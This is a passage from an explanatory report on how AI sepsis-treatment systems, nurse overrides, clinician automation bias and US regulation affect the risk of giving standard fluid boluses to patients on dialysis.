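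Shorter steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using the corrected pairing, and found that one and two hours worked best overall. Shorter steps are a large improvement for a fluid bolus, because the whole 30 mL/kg can be given within a single four-hour step.

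Fixed time steps of any length may cause problems when real decisions come at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* tested this in two simulators, a simple grid and a model of diabetes. Systems trained on regular steps adapted poorly when the intervals varied, and the usual tests on past data did not reveal this problem if the data had the same regular steps. Neither simulator represented sepsis, but sepsis care also requires decisions between four-hour marks, for example when a nurse sees a patient struggling to breathe.

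### Rules, abstention and off-policy evaluation

The simplest safeguard is a rule that forbids certain doses whatever the software has learned. The AI Clinician can choose only from treatments that physicians gave fairly often, because its developers excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that physicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 patient states, and less often in the other 237.

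This rule does little to protect dialysis patients, because it counts how often physicians chose a dose across all patients in the state. A large dose may be common there even if no physician gave it to the dialysis patients. A specific limit, such as no more than 250 milliliters before someone examines the patient, would protect them better. But the software can apply the limit only if the record shows dialysis, so it has the same difficulties as a contraindication check. The limit must also allow exceptions for dialysis patients who need more.

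Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took a broader approach in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defining four hazards in sepsis treatment and assessing the AI Clinician against them. This approach requires designers to state in advance what they consider dangerous, and experts may not agree on that for sepsis. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* acknowledges that its definition of an unsafe dose could be called subjective, since there is no established right answer. An independent panel of intensive care physicians reviewed the study's cases.

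Software can also abstain when it has too few similar patients to learn from, as COMPOSER does for sepsis risk, but it is hard to decide which patients count as similar. A state with 260 steps seems well supported even if only a handful come from dialysis patients and none of those patients received the recommended dose. To abstain when it should, the software would have to count dialysis patients separately, and it would then probably abstain for most of them.

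Before testing a system on patients, researchers use records of physicians' treatment decisions to estimate how well the system would have done, a method called off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician team used a form that weights each past patient. At each step, it divides the probability that the software would have chosen the treatment the patient received by the probability that physicians would have chosen it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios, so patients treated much as the software would have treated them count the most.

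The team assumed that the software would follow its own recommendation 99 percent of the time. If physicians chose that treatment in 20 percent of similar cases, the ratio for a patient who received it is about 5. For a patient who received a different treatment that physicians chose just as often, the ratio is about 0.002. A single disagreement between physician and software can therefore reduce a patient's weight in the result by a factor of more than two thousand, and most patients have many steps at which the two can disagree. In the test data, patients received the suggested amount of fluid only about 36 percent of the time. The result can depend on a small number of patients, very few of whom are likely to be on dialysis.

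Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, built a similar model and found that this weighting usually scored a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone above the physicians' care. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method evaluates such a policy only on patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They added that their own system often recommends treatment, so this bias cannot explain its score. The AI Clinician had therefore not simply learned to do nothing, but a method that can rank withholding treatment above intensive care needs support from other evidence before anyone relies on it to choose doses.

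The team pointed out that its comparison of doses with mortality averaged each patient's differences from the suggested dose. A patient who received a liter too much and later a liter too little therefore appeared to have received the right amount. For a dialysis patient, the first liter could already have caused harm.

Evaluation can also fail to detect that a system copies physicians' decisions without accounting for their reasons. AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), the program for a medical informatics session in November, lists a paper on sepsis systems that imitate patterns such as the withdrawal of treatment from patients in comfort care. The paper argues that two standard measures cannot detect this imitation. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude comfort care patients from their data. Excluding dialysis patients in the same way would keep their data from distorting the advice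 for other patients, but the system would then learn nothing about treating patients on dialysis.

It would be more useful to report results for dialysis patients separately. The AI Clinician's test data included 6,071 patients who had some form of dialysis during the data collection. Researchers could identify those on long-term dialysis, compare the fluid volumes the software recommended with the volumes these patients received, and have kidney specialists review the largest differences. This would show whether the software recommends large volumes to people who cannot excrete them, though it would not prove which dose was better.

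### Language models

A large language model could instead base fluid advice on medical text and a description of the patient. It can use a phrase such as "on dialysis, last session Friday" without needing a variable for it. However, its training text contains no agreed dose for septic dialysis patients, and 30 mL/kg appears throughout the guidelines and hospital protocols. A model could mention kidney failure as a reason for caution and still recommend the standard 30 mL/kg.

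A fair test would use pairs of cases identical except for dialysis and compare the fluid volumes the model recommends. Some cases should mention dialysis only in an old note, and others should leave it out, to check whether the model's output includes a question about it. The test should also include a dialysis patient who is short of fluid, since a model that always recommends restriction would give her too little. The language model added to COMPOSER helps predict sepsis, so its accuracy is not evidence about how well a model recommends doses.

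### Are any of these systems in use?

None of the studies described here reports routine use of a dose-recommending system on patients. When the AI Clinician appeared in 2018, Imperial College London announced plans to test it in British hospitals and commercialize it, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. About five months later, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

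Newer research still relies mostly on old records and simulated cases. OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, used hourly steps and data on 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 American hospitals. The researchers analyzed existing data and did not assign anyone to earlier treatment, although the headline of CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* makes it sound like a trial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on patient cases and recorded which treatments they chose.

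## Nurse override and physician review

A nurse or physician can still stop a fluid order, whether it comes from a protocol, an order form or a dose-recommending system. In Henderson, a nurse refused to give the fluid and a physician chose another treatment. Experiments in which machines give people wrong advice suggest that this safeguard is worth having but fails too often to be the only one. Nurses and physicians who stop dangerous orders also stop some good ones.

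### What a bedside check adds

A dialysis catheter is usually visible at the neck or chest. A mature fistula often looks like a thick, winding vein in the arm, and a nurse can feel the blood buzzing through it by touching it. In peritoneal dialysis, a soft tube comes out of the belly. These signs are a good reason to ask whether the patient is currently on dialysis, but they do not prove it.

The patient's own account can help show how much fluid she can tolerate. She may know when her last dialysis session ended, what she weighed afterwards and whether she still passes urine. If she cannot lie flat or finish a sentence, she may already have fluid in her lungs. These signs are a reason to examine her before the infusion starts, but they don't establish a diagnosis because pneumonia can also cause them.

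Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, said some patients look unwell before their lab results or monitor show a problem.

There is some evidence that these impressions are informative. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four wards to score their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. The scores predicted which patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. But only 169 such events occurred in 31,159 patient-shifts, or one in 184. When deterioration is this rare, even a nurse with good instincts will worry about many patients who do not deteriorate.

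Columbia University researchers built a warning system, CONCERN, on the same idea. It scores a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write, since nurses check more often on patients they are worried about. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent. Patients were also about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognized their decline sooner. Both studies concern deterioration in general, and neither measured how often nurses notice that a septic patient is on dialysis.

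### The steps of an override

"Override" can mean several things, and each needs a different person and a different entry in the record.

| Objection | Who can act | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The patient does not have sepsis | A prescriber dismisses the alert | The other explanation, such as a chronically high creatinine |
| She may have sepsis, but this volume is unsafe | A nurse holds the infusion and a prescriber changes the order | Dialysis, the findings at the bedside, the new volume and the reason for it |
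| Nobody has examined her yet | A nurse or prescriber pauses the bolus | The time of the pause and who will examine her |

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) describe TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*. The system marks a flagged patient in the record without interrupting anyone. A physician or advanced practice provider can open the alert, see the reasons for it, and enter whether the patient currently has sepsis. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on, but does not enter the final answer.

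For a dialysis patient with an infected catheter, the correct answer to that question is yes. A physician who answers no because she is worried about the fluid may also delay the antibiotics, so her objection to the fluid has to go into the order itself.

An override also takes time. Clinicians evaluated 53 percent of TREWS alerts within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. These figures cover all flagged patients, and staff probably respond faster when a patient's blood pressure is collapsing. But at 999 milliliters an hour, the rate on one of the order forms described earlier, a patient receives about a liter if the nurse waits an hour for an answer. If the nurse has to keep the infusion running until a physician approves a change, the approval may come after most of the harm has occurred. It is safer for the nurse to pause the bolus before calling the physician.

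### Melissa Beebe and the leukemia patient

*Nurses vs. AI*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert for a patient of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because it did not account for the patient's leukemia. She said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for a flagged patient, that she needed a physician's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test came back negative.

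UC Davis disputed her account of the rules. It told the Journal that protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. It said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care."

Both accounts could be sincere, since a written policy can call a step optional while the nurses on a ward learn to treat it as an order. The nurses' understanding matters more for the patient, because a nurse who believes she will be punished for skipping the step acts as if it were required.

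The negative test does not show that the hospital was wrong to want it. Patients with leukemia are prone to infections as well as false alerts, and blood cultures are often negative even in patients with sepsis. For a patient like this, a blood draw is a minor burden compared with the risk of missing an infection.

Unlike a blood culture, a fluid bolus can seriously harm a dialysis patient and is slow to reverse. A hospital could reasonably let a nurse hold a bolus on her own authority until a physician has examined the patient, while still requiring a physician's approval to skip a blood culture. A single override rule for the whole sepsis protocol wouldn't account for this difference in risk.

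National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24 percent, or about 250, said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 31 percent said they could not, and 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The survey is a poor guide to how common such conflicts are, because the union has a stake in the results and the question combined staffing with treatment. But it suggests that many nurses either lack the right to override or do not know they have it.

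### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers can test for it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice, which hospitals cannot do.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they published in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient. Depending on the case, participants saw the patient's data alone or with a predicted risk of an emergency, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

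Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate predictions than they did without help, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. They handled some of the cases with misleading predictions easily on their own and got them wrong only when shown the bad prediction. Morey and colleagues found no sign that people had stopped trying, and concluded that participants could not reliably tell when the prediction was wrong.

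*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that almost all participants in the experiment were students, most of them undergraduates. They monitored patients remotely and could not examine them or ask questions, so the experiment is closer to a physician signing an order at a workstation than to a nurse at the bedside.

Qualified clinicians also follow wrong advice. The Hospitalist reported a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to assess written cases of respiratory failure. They were right 73 percent of the time without help. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

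Experience partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings dropped from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

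The newest experiment, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 short cases that came with an AI recommendation, 11 of which were wrong. Participants accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones, and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, so they could see that about half were wrong.

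This was a small pilot study. The participants came from a paid online panel that did not verify their licenses, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which makes the group look slightly more skeptical than it was. Most nurses also do not normally diagnose patients. The 50 percent figure may be a poor guide to how nurses judge whether their own patient can safely receive two liters of fluid.

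The most relevant experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had a better result. Researchers at Imperial College London put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, choosing hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe.

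The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. Including requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the share to 92 percent. They also said they would stop 29 percent of the safe ones.

Several features of the study design could explain why these physicians did so much better. They examined the patient and wrote down their own dose before they saw any advice. They had no time pressure, and they knew nobody had tested the system on live patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, whereas a standard bolus is harder to question because physicians routinely order it for other patients.

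The 29 percent rate of stopping suitable advice matters as much as the 83 percent rate of stopping unsafe advice. At these rates, if physicians reviewed 1,000 fluid orders, ten of them unsafe because the patient is on dialysis, they would stop about eight of the unsafe orders and 287 of the suitable ones. In the experiment, physicians who stopped the advice replaced it with their own dose, so few of those 287 patients would go without fluid. But many could get it later, while someone reconsiders the order.

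### Whether explanations help

In these experiments, explaining how the software reached its advice mostly did not help people avoid following wrong advice. It should have helped if they followed the advice because they could not see the reasoning behind it.

In the Michigan study, some clinicians saw which parts of an X-ray the model had relied on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that these explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they saw the biased model's explanations, compared with 11.3 points when they didn't. Morey and colleagues found that adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Their display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo told Ohio State University "swept everything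 else away."

In the Imperial simulation, eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians looked at the recommendation screen about 37 percent more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong.

Explanations add little to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent on their own, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent with the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

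Explanations may still persuade clinicians to use a tool. In *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, Smith quotes Kathleen Blake of the American Medical Association, who credits part of TREWS's success to showing users why an alert fired. Persuading clinicians to use a tool is different from helping them spot its mistakes, and the two could conflict if an explanation makes a wrong alert more convincing.

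If an alert for a dialysis patient listed "creatinine 7" as its reason, this would help a nurse who knows about the dialysis, because she would recognize the value as normal for this patient. A nurse who does not know might take it as further proof of sepsis. A line stating that the record contains no information about dialysis would probably be more useful to her than an explanation of the score.

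### How often clinicians dismiss alerts, and how often they are right

Experiments use invented cases, but Henry and colleagues analyzed the use of TREWS with real patients at five hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington from April 2018 to March 2020. The system screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591 of them. It flagged 82 percent of the 9,805 sepsis cases that the researchers later identified from the records.

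Clinicians entered an answer for 89 percent of flagged patients, whereas earlier systems typically drew a response to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the patients they evaluated and dismissed the alert in the rest. Among patients who met the researchers' criteria for sepsis, they confirmed 71 percent and dismissed 29 percent.

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis by the study's criteria | No sepsis by those criteria | Total |
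|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |

Clinicians were right in about seven of every eight dismissals, but they still dismissed some 2,200 alerts that the study counted as correct. Nearly half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet the criteria, and some of those patients presumably received unnecessary treatment.

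The table probably overstates the accuracy of clinicians' confirmations, because the criteria for sepsis relied partly on orders that show a suspected infection, and a clinician who confirms an alert is more likely to write such orders. It probably also understates the accuracy of dismissals, because clinicians had to say whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Someone who dismissed an alert on Monday may have been right, even if the patient developed sepsis on Wednesday.

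Henry and colleagues examined which correct alerts clinicians dismiss, using data from 2,463 patients with sepsis who received a prompt evaluation and a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients, again 29 percent. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient was younger, was severely ill in other ways or lacked key symptoms of sepsis, or if the alert came in the evening or at night. Emergency department staff and people who had recently used the tool were less likely to dismiss one.

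A study by Abou Dagher and colleagues suggests that hemodialysis patients with sepsis often arrive without a fever. A clinician who sees no fever may therefore dismiss a correct alert.

Henry and colleagues also checked whether clinicians responded differently to patients with conditions that make large volumes of fluid a concern, including chronic kidney disease and heart failure. They found no significant association between these conditions and either ignoring or wrongly dismissing the alert. This is mildly reassuring because it gives no sign that concern about fluid led physicians to reject the diagnosis. But the researchers did not report dialysis patients separately, and most people with chronic kidney disease are not on dialysis.

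### Why the TREWS comparison is not a randomized one

Among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared, those whose clinician evaluated the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.12 hours sooner than the others, after adjustment for differences between patients. For those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the difference was 1.85 hours. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that the system lowered hospital mortality from sepsis by 18 percent.

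The hospitals switched the alert on for every patient in the participating units, without randomization, and clinicians decided when and how to respond. A physician confirms an alert because she believes the patient has sepsis, and that belief also leads her to order antibiotics, so she might have ordered them just as fast without the alert.

The two antibiotic figures show this effect. The 1.12-hour gain counts prompt dismissals among the clinicians who used the tool. For the 1.85-hour figure, the researchers moved those dismissals to the comparison group. A clinician who has just ruled out sepsis is unlikely to order antibiotics soon, so the move made the comparison group slower and the benefit of confirming look larger.

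Patients with obvious sepsis add to the problem because clinicians recognize them quickly with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and severity, but the record does not contain everything a physician sees. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University had a financial interest in the product, which the article declares. The findings are a good reason to answer alerts promptly, but they do not establish how many hours or lives this saves, and they do not cover fluid treatment.

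### Why two reviewers are worth less than they seem

Hospitals often have both a nurse and a physician check an order before it reaches the patient, but multiplying their chances of catching a mistake can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 sepsis alerts include 500 dialysis patients, and a software check with 90 percent sensitivity recognizes 450 of them. The other 50 have low blood pressure, and their order forms offer the full bolus.

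Nobody has measured how often a nurse or physician would notice in time, so this example borrows the rates at which people rejected wrong advice in two experiments. The nurse catches 50 percent, as in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, and the physician 83 percent, as in the Imperial simulation. If the two judge independently, the number of patients whom both miss is

50 × 0.50 × 0.17 = 4.25

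or about four in 500. The software, the nurse and the physician together would protect more than 99 percent of dialysis patients.

In practice, the nurse and the physician react to the same alert. Suppose that in half of the 50 cases it dominates the scene: the charge nurse has called out "sepsis", the shift is busy, and the fistula is under a sleeve. In these cases the nurse misses the dialysis 80 percent of the time and the physician 32 percent. In the other 25 cases someone looks at the patient first, and they miss it only 20 and 2 percent of the time. On average the nurse still catches 50 percent and the physician 83 percent, exactly as before. But now the number of patients whom both miss is

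(25 × 0.80 × 0.32) + (25 × 0.20 × 0.02) = 6.4 + 0.1 = 6.5

| Who reviews the order | Patients missed, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 25 |
| Physician alone | 8.5 |
| Both, judging independently | 4.25 |
| Both, influenced by the same alert | 6.5 |
| Both, if the nurse misses every patient the physician misses | 8.5 |

Compared with a physician alone, an independent nurse would save 4.25 more patients from an unexamined bolus. When the same alert influences both, she saves two more. In the worst case, she still catches half of all the mistakes but saves no additional patients, because the physician would have caught the same ones anyway. An audit that tested the nurse and the physician separately would find the same rates in all three situations, so it would not reveal the difference.

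The physician's 83 percent is also too high, since it comes from people who had time to examine the patient. A physician who signs the order from another room cannot see a catheter. If she noticed only 30 percent of the dialysis patients, another invented figure, she and an independent nurse would together miss 17.5 of the 50.

Evidence on how much one colleague can sway another is limited. In the Imperial simulation, the actor playing the nurse made three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind about an unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping it to accepting it. The effect was small, but the physicians had already committed to a dose. The bigger risk may be that the nurse and physician both start from the alert, so neither needs persuading to follow it.

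To be useful, the second reviewer needs information that does not depend on the alert. A hospital could have the nurse record whether the patient is on dialysis before anyone opens the fluid order. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before they look at a recommendation, practice on simulated cases with deliberately wrong advice, and stop for a "time-out" when the advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. Improving the software to raise the check's sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent would also halve every number in the table, without adding work for the staff.

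### Where nurses, hospitals and developers stand

In public, nearly everyone involved agrees that clinicians should have the last word. The disagreement is about whether they have it in practice.

Nurses' unions argue that the right to override is of little use on an understaffed ward. Members of the New York State Nurses Association told a City Council committee in November 2025 that large private hospitals were spending money on AI while units remained short of nurses. The association's president, Nancy Hagans, told Scientific American that hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that once governed new medical technology. Beebe, also a California Nurses Association representative, used a clause in the union's contract to demand a discussion before UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. She said its alerts were vague and that nurses caught the sickest patients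 faster. UC Davis dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying it offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

The unions have an interest in staffing levels and can use alerts to argue their case, but that does not make their argument wrong. Mitchell estimated that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and bedside staff have to evaluate each one, which takes them away from other patients. In the TREWS study, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many others in the previous 24 hours.

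The American Nurses Association takes a milder position. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Hagland (2026) interviewed Goettl, chief nursing officer of the association's parent organization, the American Nurses Enterprise. He worries that companies develop clinical tools without nurses, and that these tools may add to nurses' work without solving a problem they have. But he called sepsis prediction an exciting area. Software can follow a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours and connect it with a borderline fever and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. He wants a triage nurse and a nurse who specializes in information systems to take part when a hospital redesigns triage. The triage nurse would probably be the first to point out that many dialysis patients arrive with no record.

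Hospitals describe their alerts as support for staff. Kaiser Permanente, where Mitchell works, told Scientific American that care teams still make the decisions and that it continuously tests and monitors its tools. UC Davis told the Journal much the same. These statements describe policy, and a charge nurse on a busy night may not follow even a sound policy.

Developers defend their products by citing results and design. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found that its sepsis model improved outcomes, and that a newer version performs better. Suchi Saria, who led the TREWS research and founded the company that sells the system, said of clinicians, "They can choose to disagree because we don't want to take autonomy away." Her software does let clinicians ignore a flag, but the hospital, not the developer, controls whether supervisors let nurses do so.

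Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that hospitals should ask nurses first, and believe the nurse if the nurse and the doctor disagree. This makes sense as a rule for designing software, because nurses see where a tool gets in the way, but it goes too far as a rule for treatment. A nurse can be wrong about a patient who looks swollen but needs fluid, so the nurse's observation should lead to an examination by someone who can change the order.

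Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Other clinicians warned that staff who face penalties for overriding an alert will come to rely on it more. If so, penalties for wrong overrides will gradually discourage correct ones too.

### What makes an override workable

A nurse needs time to examine the patient before the infusion starts. Checking for dialysis takes about a minute, so the obstacle is usually a rule or habit of starting fluids first. Hospitals can add the check to an existing task, such as taking the first blood pressure, when nurses already need to know whether either arm has a fistula. Evenings and nights need the most attention because clinicians in the TREWS study were most likely to dismiss a correct alert then.

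A nurse's authority to override the protocol should match the risk. She could be allowed to pause a large bolus when she finds a catheter or fistula, hears crackles in the lungs or learns that the patient has missed a dialysis session, but she should not be allowed to cancel the antibiotics or leave a very low blood pressure untreated. The pause should be short, any small first dose can go ahead, and a physician should come to the bedside within minutes.

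That physician has to be a specific person. Hart got help because a physician happened to overhear the argument. If a protocol only requires the nurse to "notify the provider", she has to work out who that is, and on a night shift two doctors may each assume that the other has answered. The alert can show the responsible physician's name and telephone number, with a second physician's details if the first does not respond within, say, ten minutes. The physician should examine the patient in person before ordering the full volume, because a decision made from the chart alone misses the same things the software does.

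Hospitals should not penalize a nurse who pauses an infusion in good faith, even if she turns out to be wrong. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey at several hospitals, found that nurses who felt safe to question an AI system's output also had a more favorable attitude toward using it. The survey cannot show which caused which, but it gives hospitals no reason to fear that letting nurses object will turn them against the software. The conflicting accounts from UC Davis suggest that hospitals need to put this protection in writing and make sure charge nurses know about it.

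When a nurse pauses an infusion, staff should record what the nurse found, when the nurse called the physician, when the physician arrived and what the patient received. Reviewers can then count the pauses that prevented a dangerous bolus and those that delayed fluid for a patient who needed it. They should also review dialysis patients whose infusion nobody paused, because a ward may have no recorded overrides either because its software works very well or because its nurses have stopped objecting.

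## Regulation, liability and incident reporting

US law regulates the software that detects sepsis more closely than the treatment protocol that follows an alert, though the protocol may be more dangerous for a dialysis patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can treat a sepsis alert as a medical device and require evidence that it works. A hospital needs no outside approval for an order form that offers 30 mL/kg of fluid for a patient who makes no urine.

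### When a sepsis alert is a medical device

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
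- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, for example from a patient's record.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or recommends options.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

An alert that reads a continuous stream from a bedside monitor fails the test because it analyzes a signal. One that uses only charted values and laboratory results may still fail, because a clinician who has to act at once has little time to check the software's reasoning, even if the screen displays it.

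FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software treated urgency as a reason why software could not count as merely supporting a decision. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the January 2026 revision moved this limit to the criterion on independent review but left the agency's approach to time-critical software largely unchanged. CITI Program, a training provider, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that FDA still considers devices. An alert that fires while a patient is arriving by ambulance is therefore probably a device, even if it shows "creatinine 7" as its reason. It is less clear whether a daily list of higher-risk ward patients is a device, because FDA has not defined "time-critical".

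The revision also made it easier for software to offer a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how FDA will decide whether only one option is appropriate. A program that recommended only 30 mL/kg for a septic dialysis patient would have trouble qualifying, since physicians can reasonably choose a smaller dose or an early vasopressor.

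FDA regulates order sets less strictly than sepsis alerts. Its 2022 guidance listed condition-specific order sets, from which a clinician chooses, as an example of exempt decision support. A company may therefore need FDA's permission to sell a sepsis alert, while the hospital's own committee sets the default fluid volume in the order set.

Guidance does not bind courts or companies, and software that meets the definition of a device may still be in use without authorization. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without authorization.

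### Authorized sepsis tools

In April 2024 the FDA authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, a machine-learning tool from the Chicago company Prenosis. It uses up to 22 measurements, including kidney tests, to place a patient in one of four risk categories for sepsis within 24 hours. It is authorized for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, not for screening every arriving patient. The statement of authorized use does not exclude dialysis patients or give them a separate cut-off. It also warns against using the score as the sole basis for diagnosing sepsis.

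The FDA has cleared blood tests for the same purpose, such as Cytovale's IntelliSep, which examines how white blood cells change shape under pressure. These tests analyze a blood sample rather than the patient's record. Authorization of either kind of product covers only detection, so it does not indicate how much fluid a patient can tolerate.

### What developers must disclose

Nearly all American hospitals use federally certified record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) oversees the certification and, since January 2025, has required developers of certified systems to describe the predictive tools they supply. The description, often called a model card, covers the inputs, the training data, the intended patients, uses the developer warns against, and test results. A hospital could use it to check whether a sepsis model relied on creatinine,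 but ONC never required separate test results for dialysis patients.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on October 28, 2026, withdraws the requirement for model cards and risk management of predictive tools, effective December 28, as Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC did so because developers had said that most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is believable, but a model card is more useful to the committee that chooses the software than to a nurse treating a patient in shock. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

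The rule also deletes a reference to checking for drug interactions and drug allergies. This should change little in patient care, because certified systems must still be able to use medication and allergy data for such checks. Even before the rule, the list did not include a check of fluid orders against dialysis.

From now on, hospitals will have to get much of this information through their contracts. A hospital buying a sepsis alert could require the developer to list the inputs and report sensitivity and false alarms among dialysis patients. A small hospital has less power than a large chain to insist on this.

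Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes SB 503, a California law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, four days after the federal requirement ends. Developers of AI decision support will have to give hospitals documentation of training data, performance, foreseeable risks and tests for bias. Hospitals will have to monitor the effects.

### Discrimination rules and European law

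A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes even paper flow charts. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. ONC's October rule concerns certification and does not change this duty. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to keep assessing their obligations under nondiscrimination laws.

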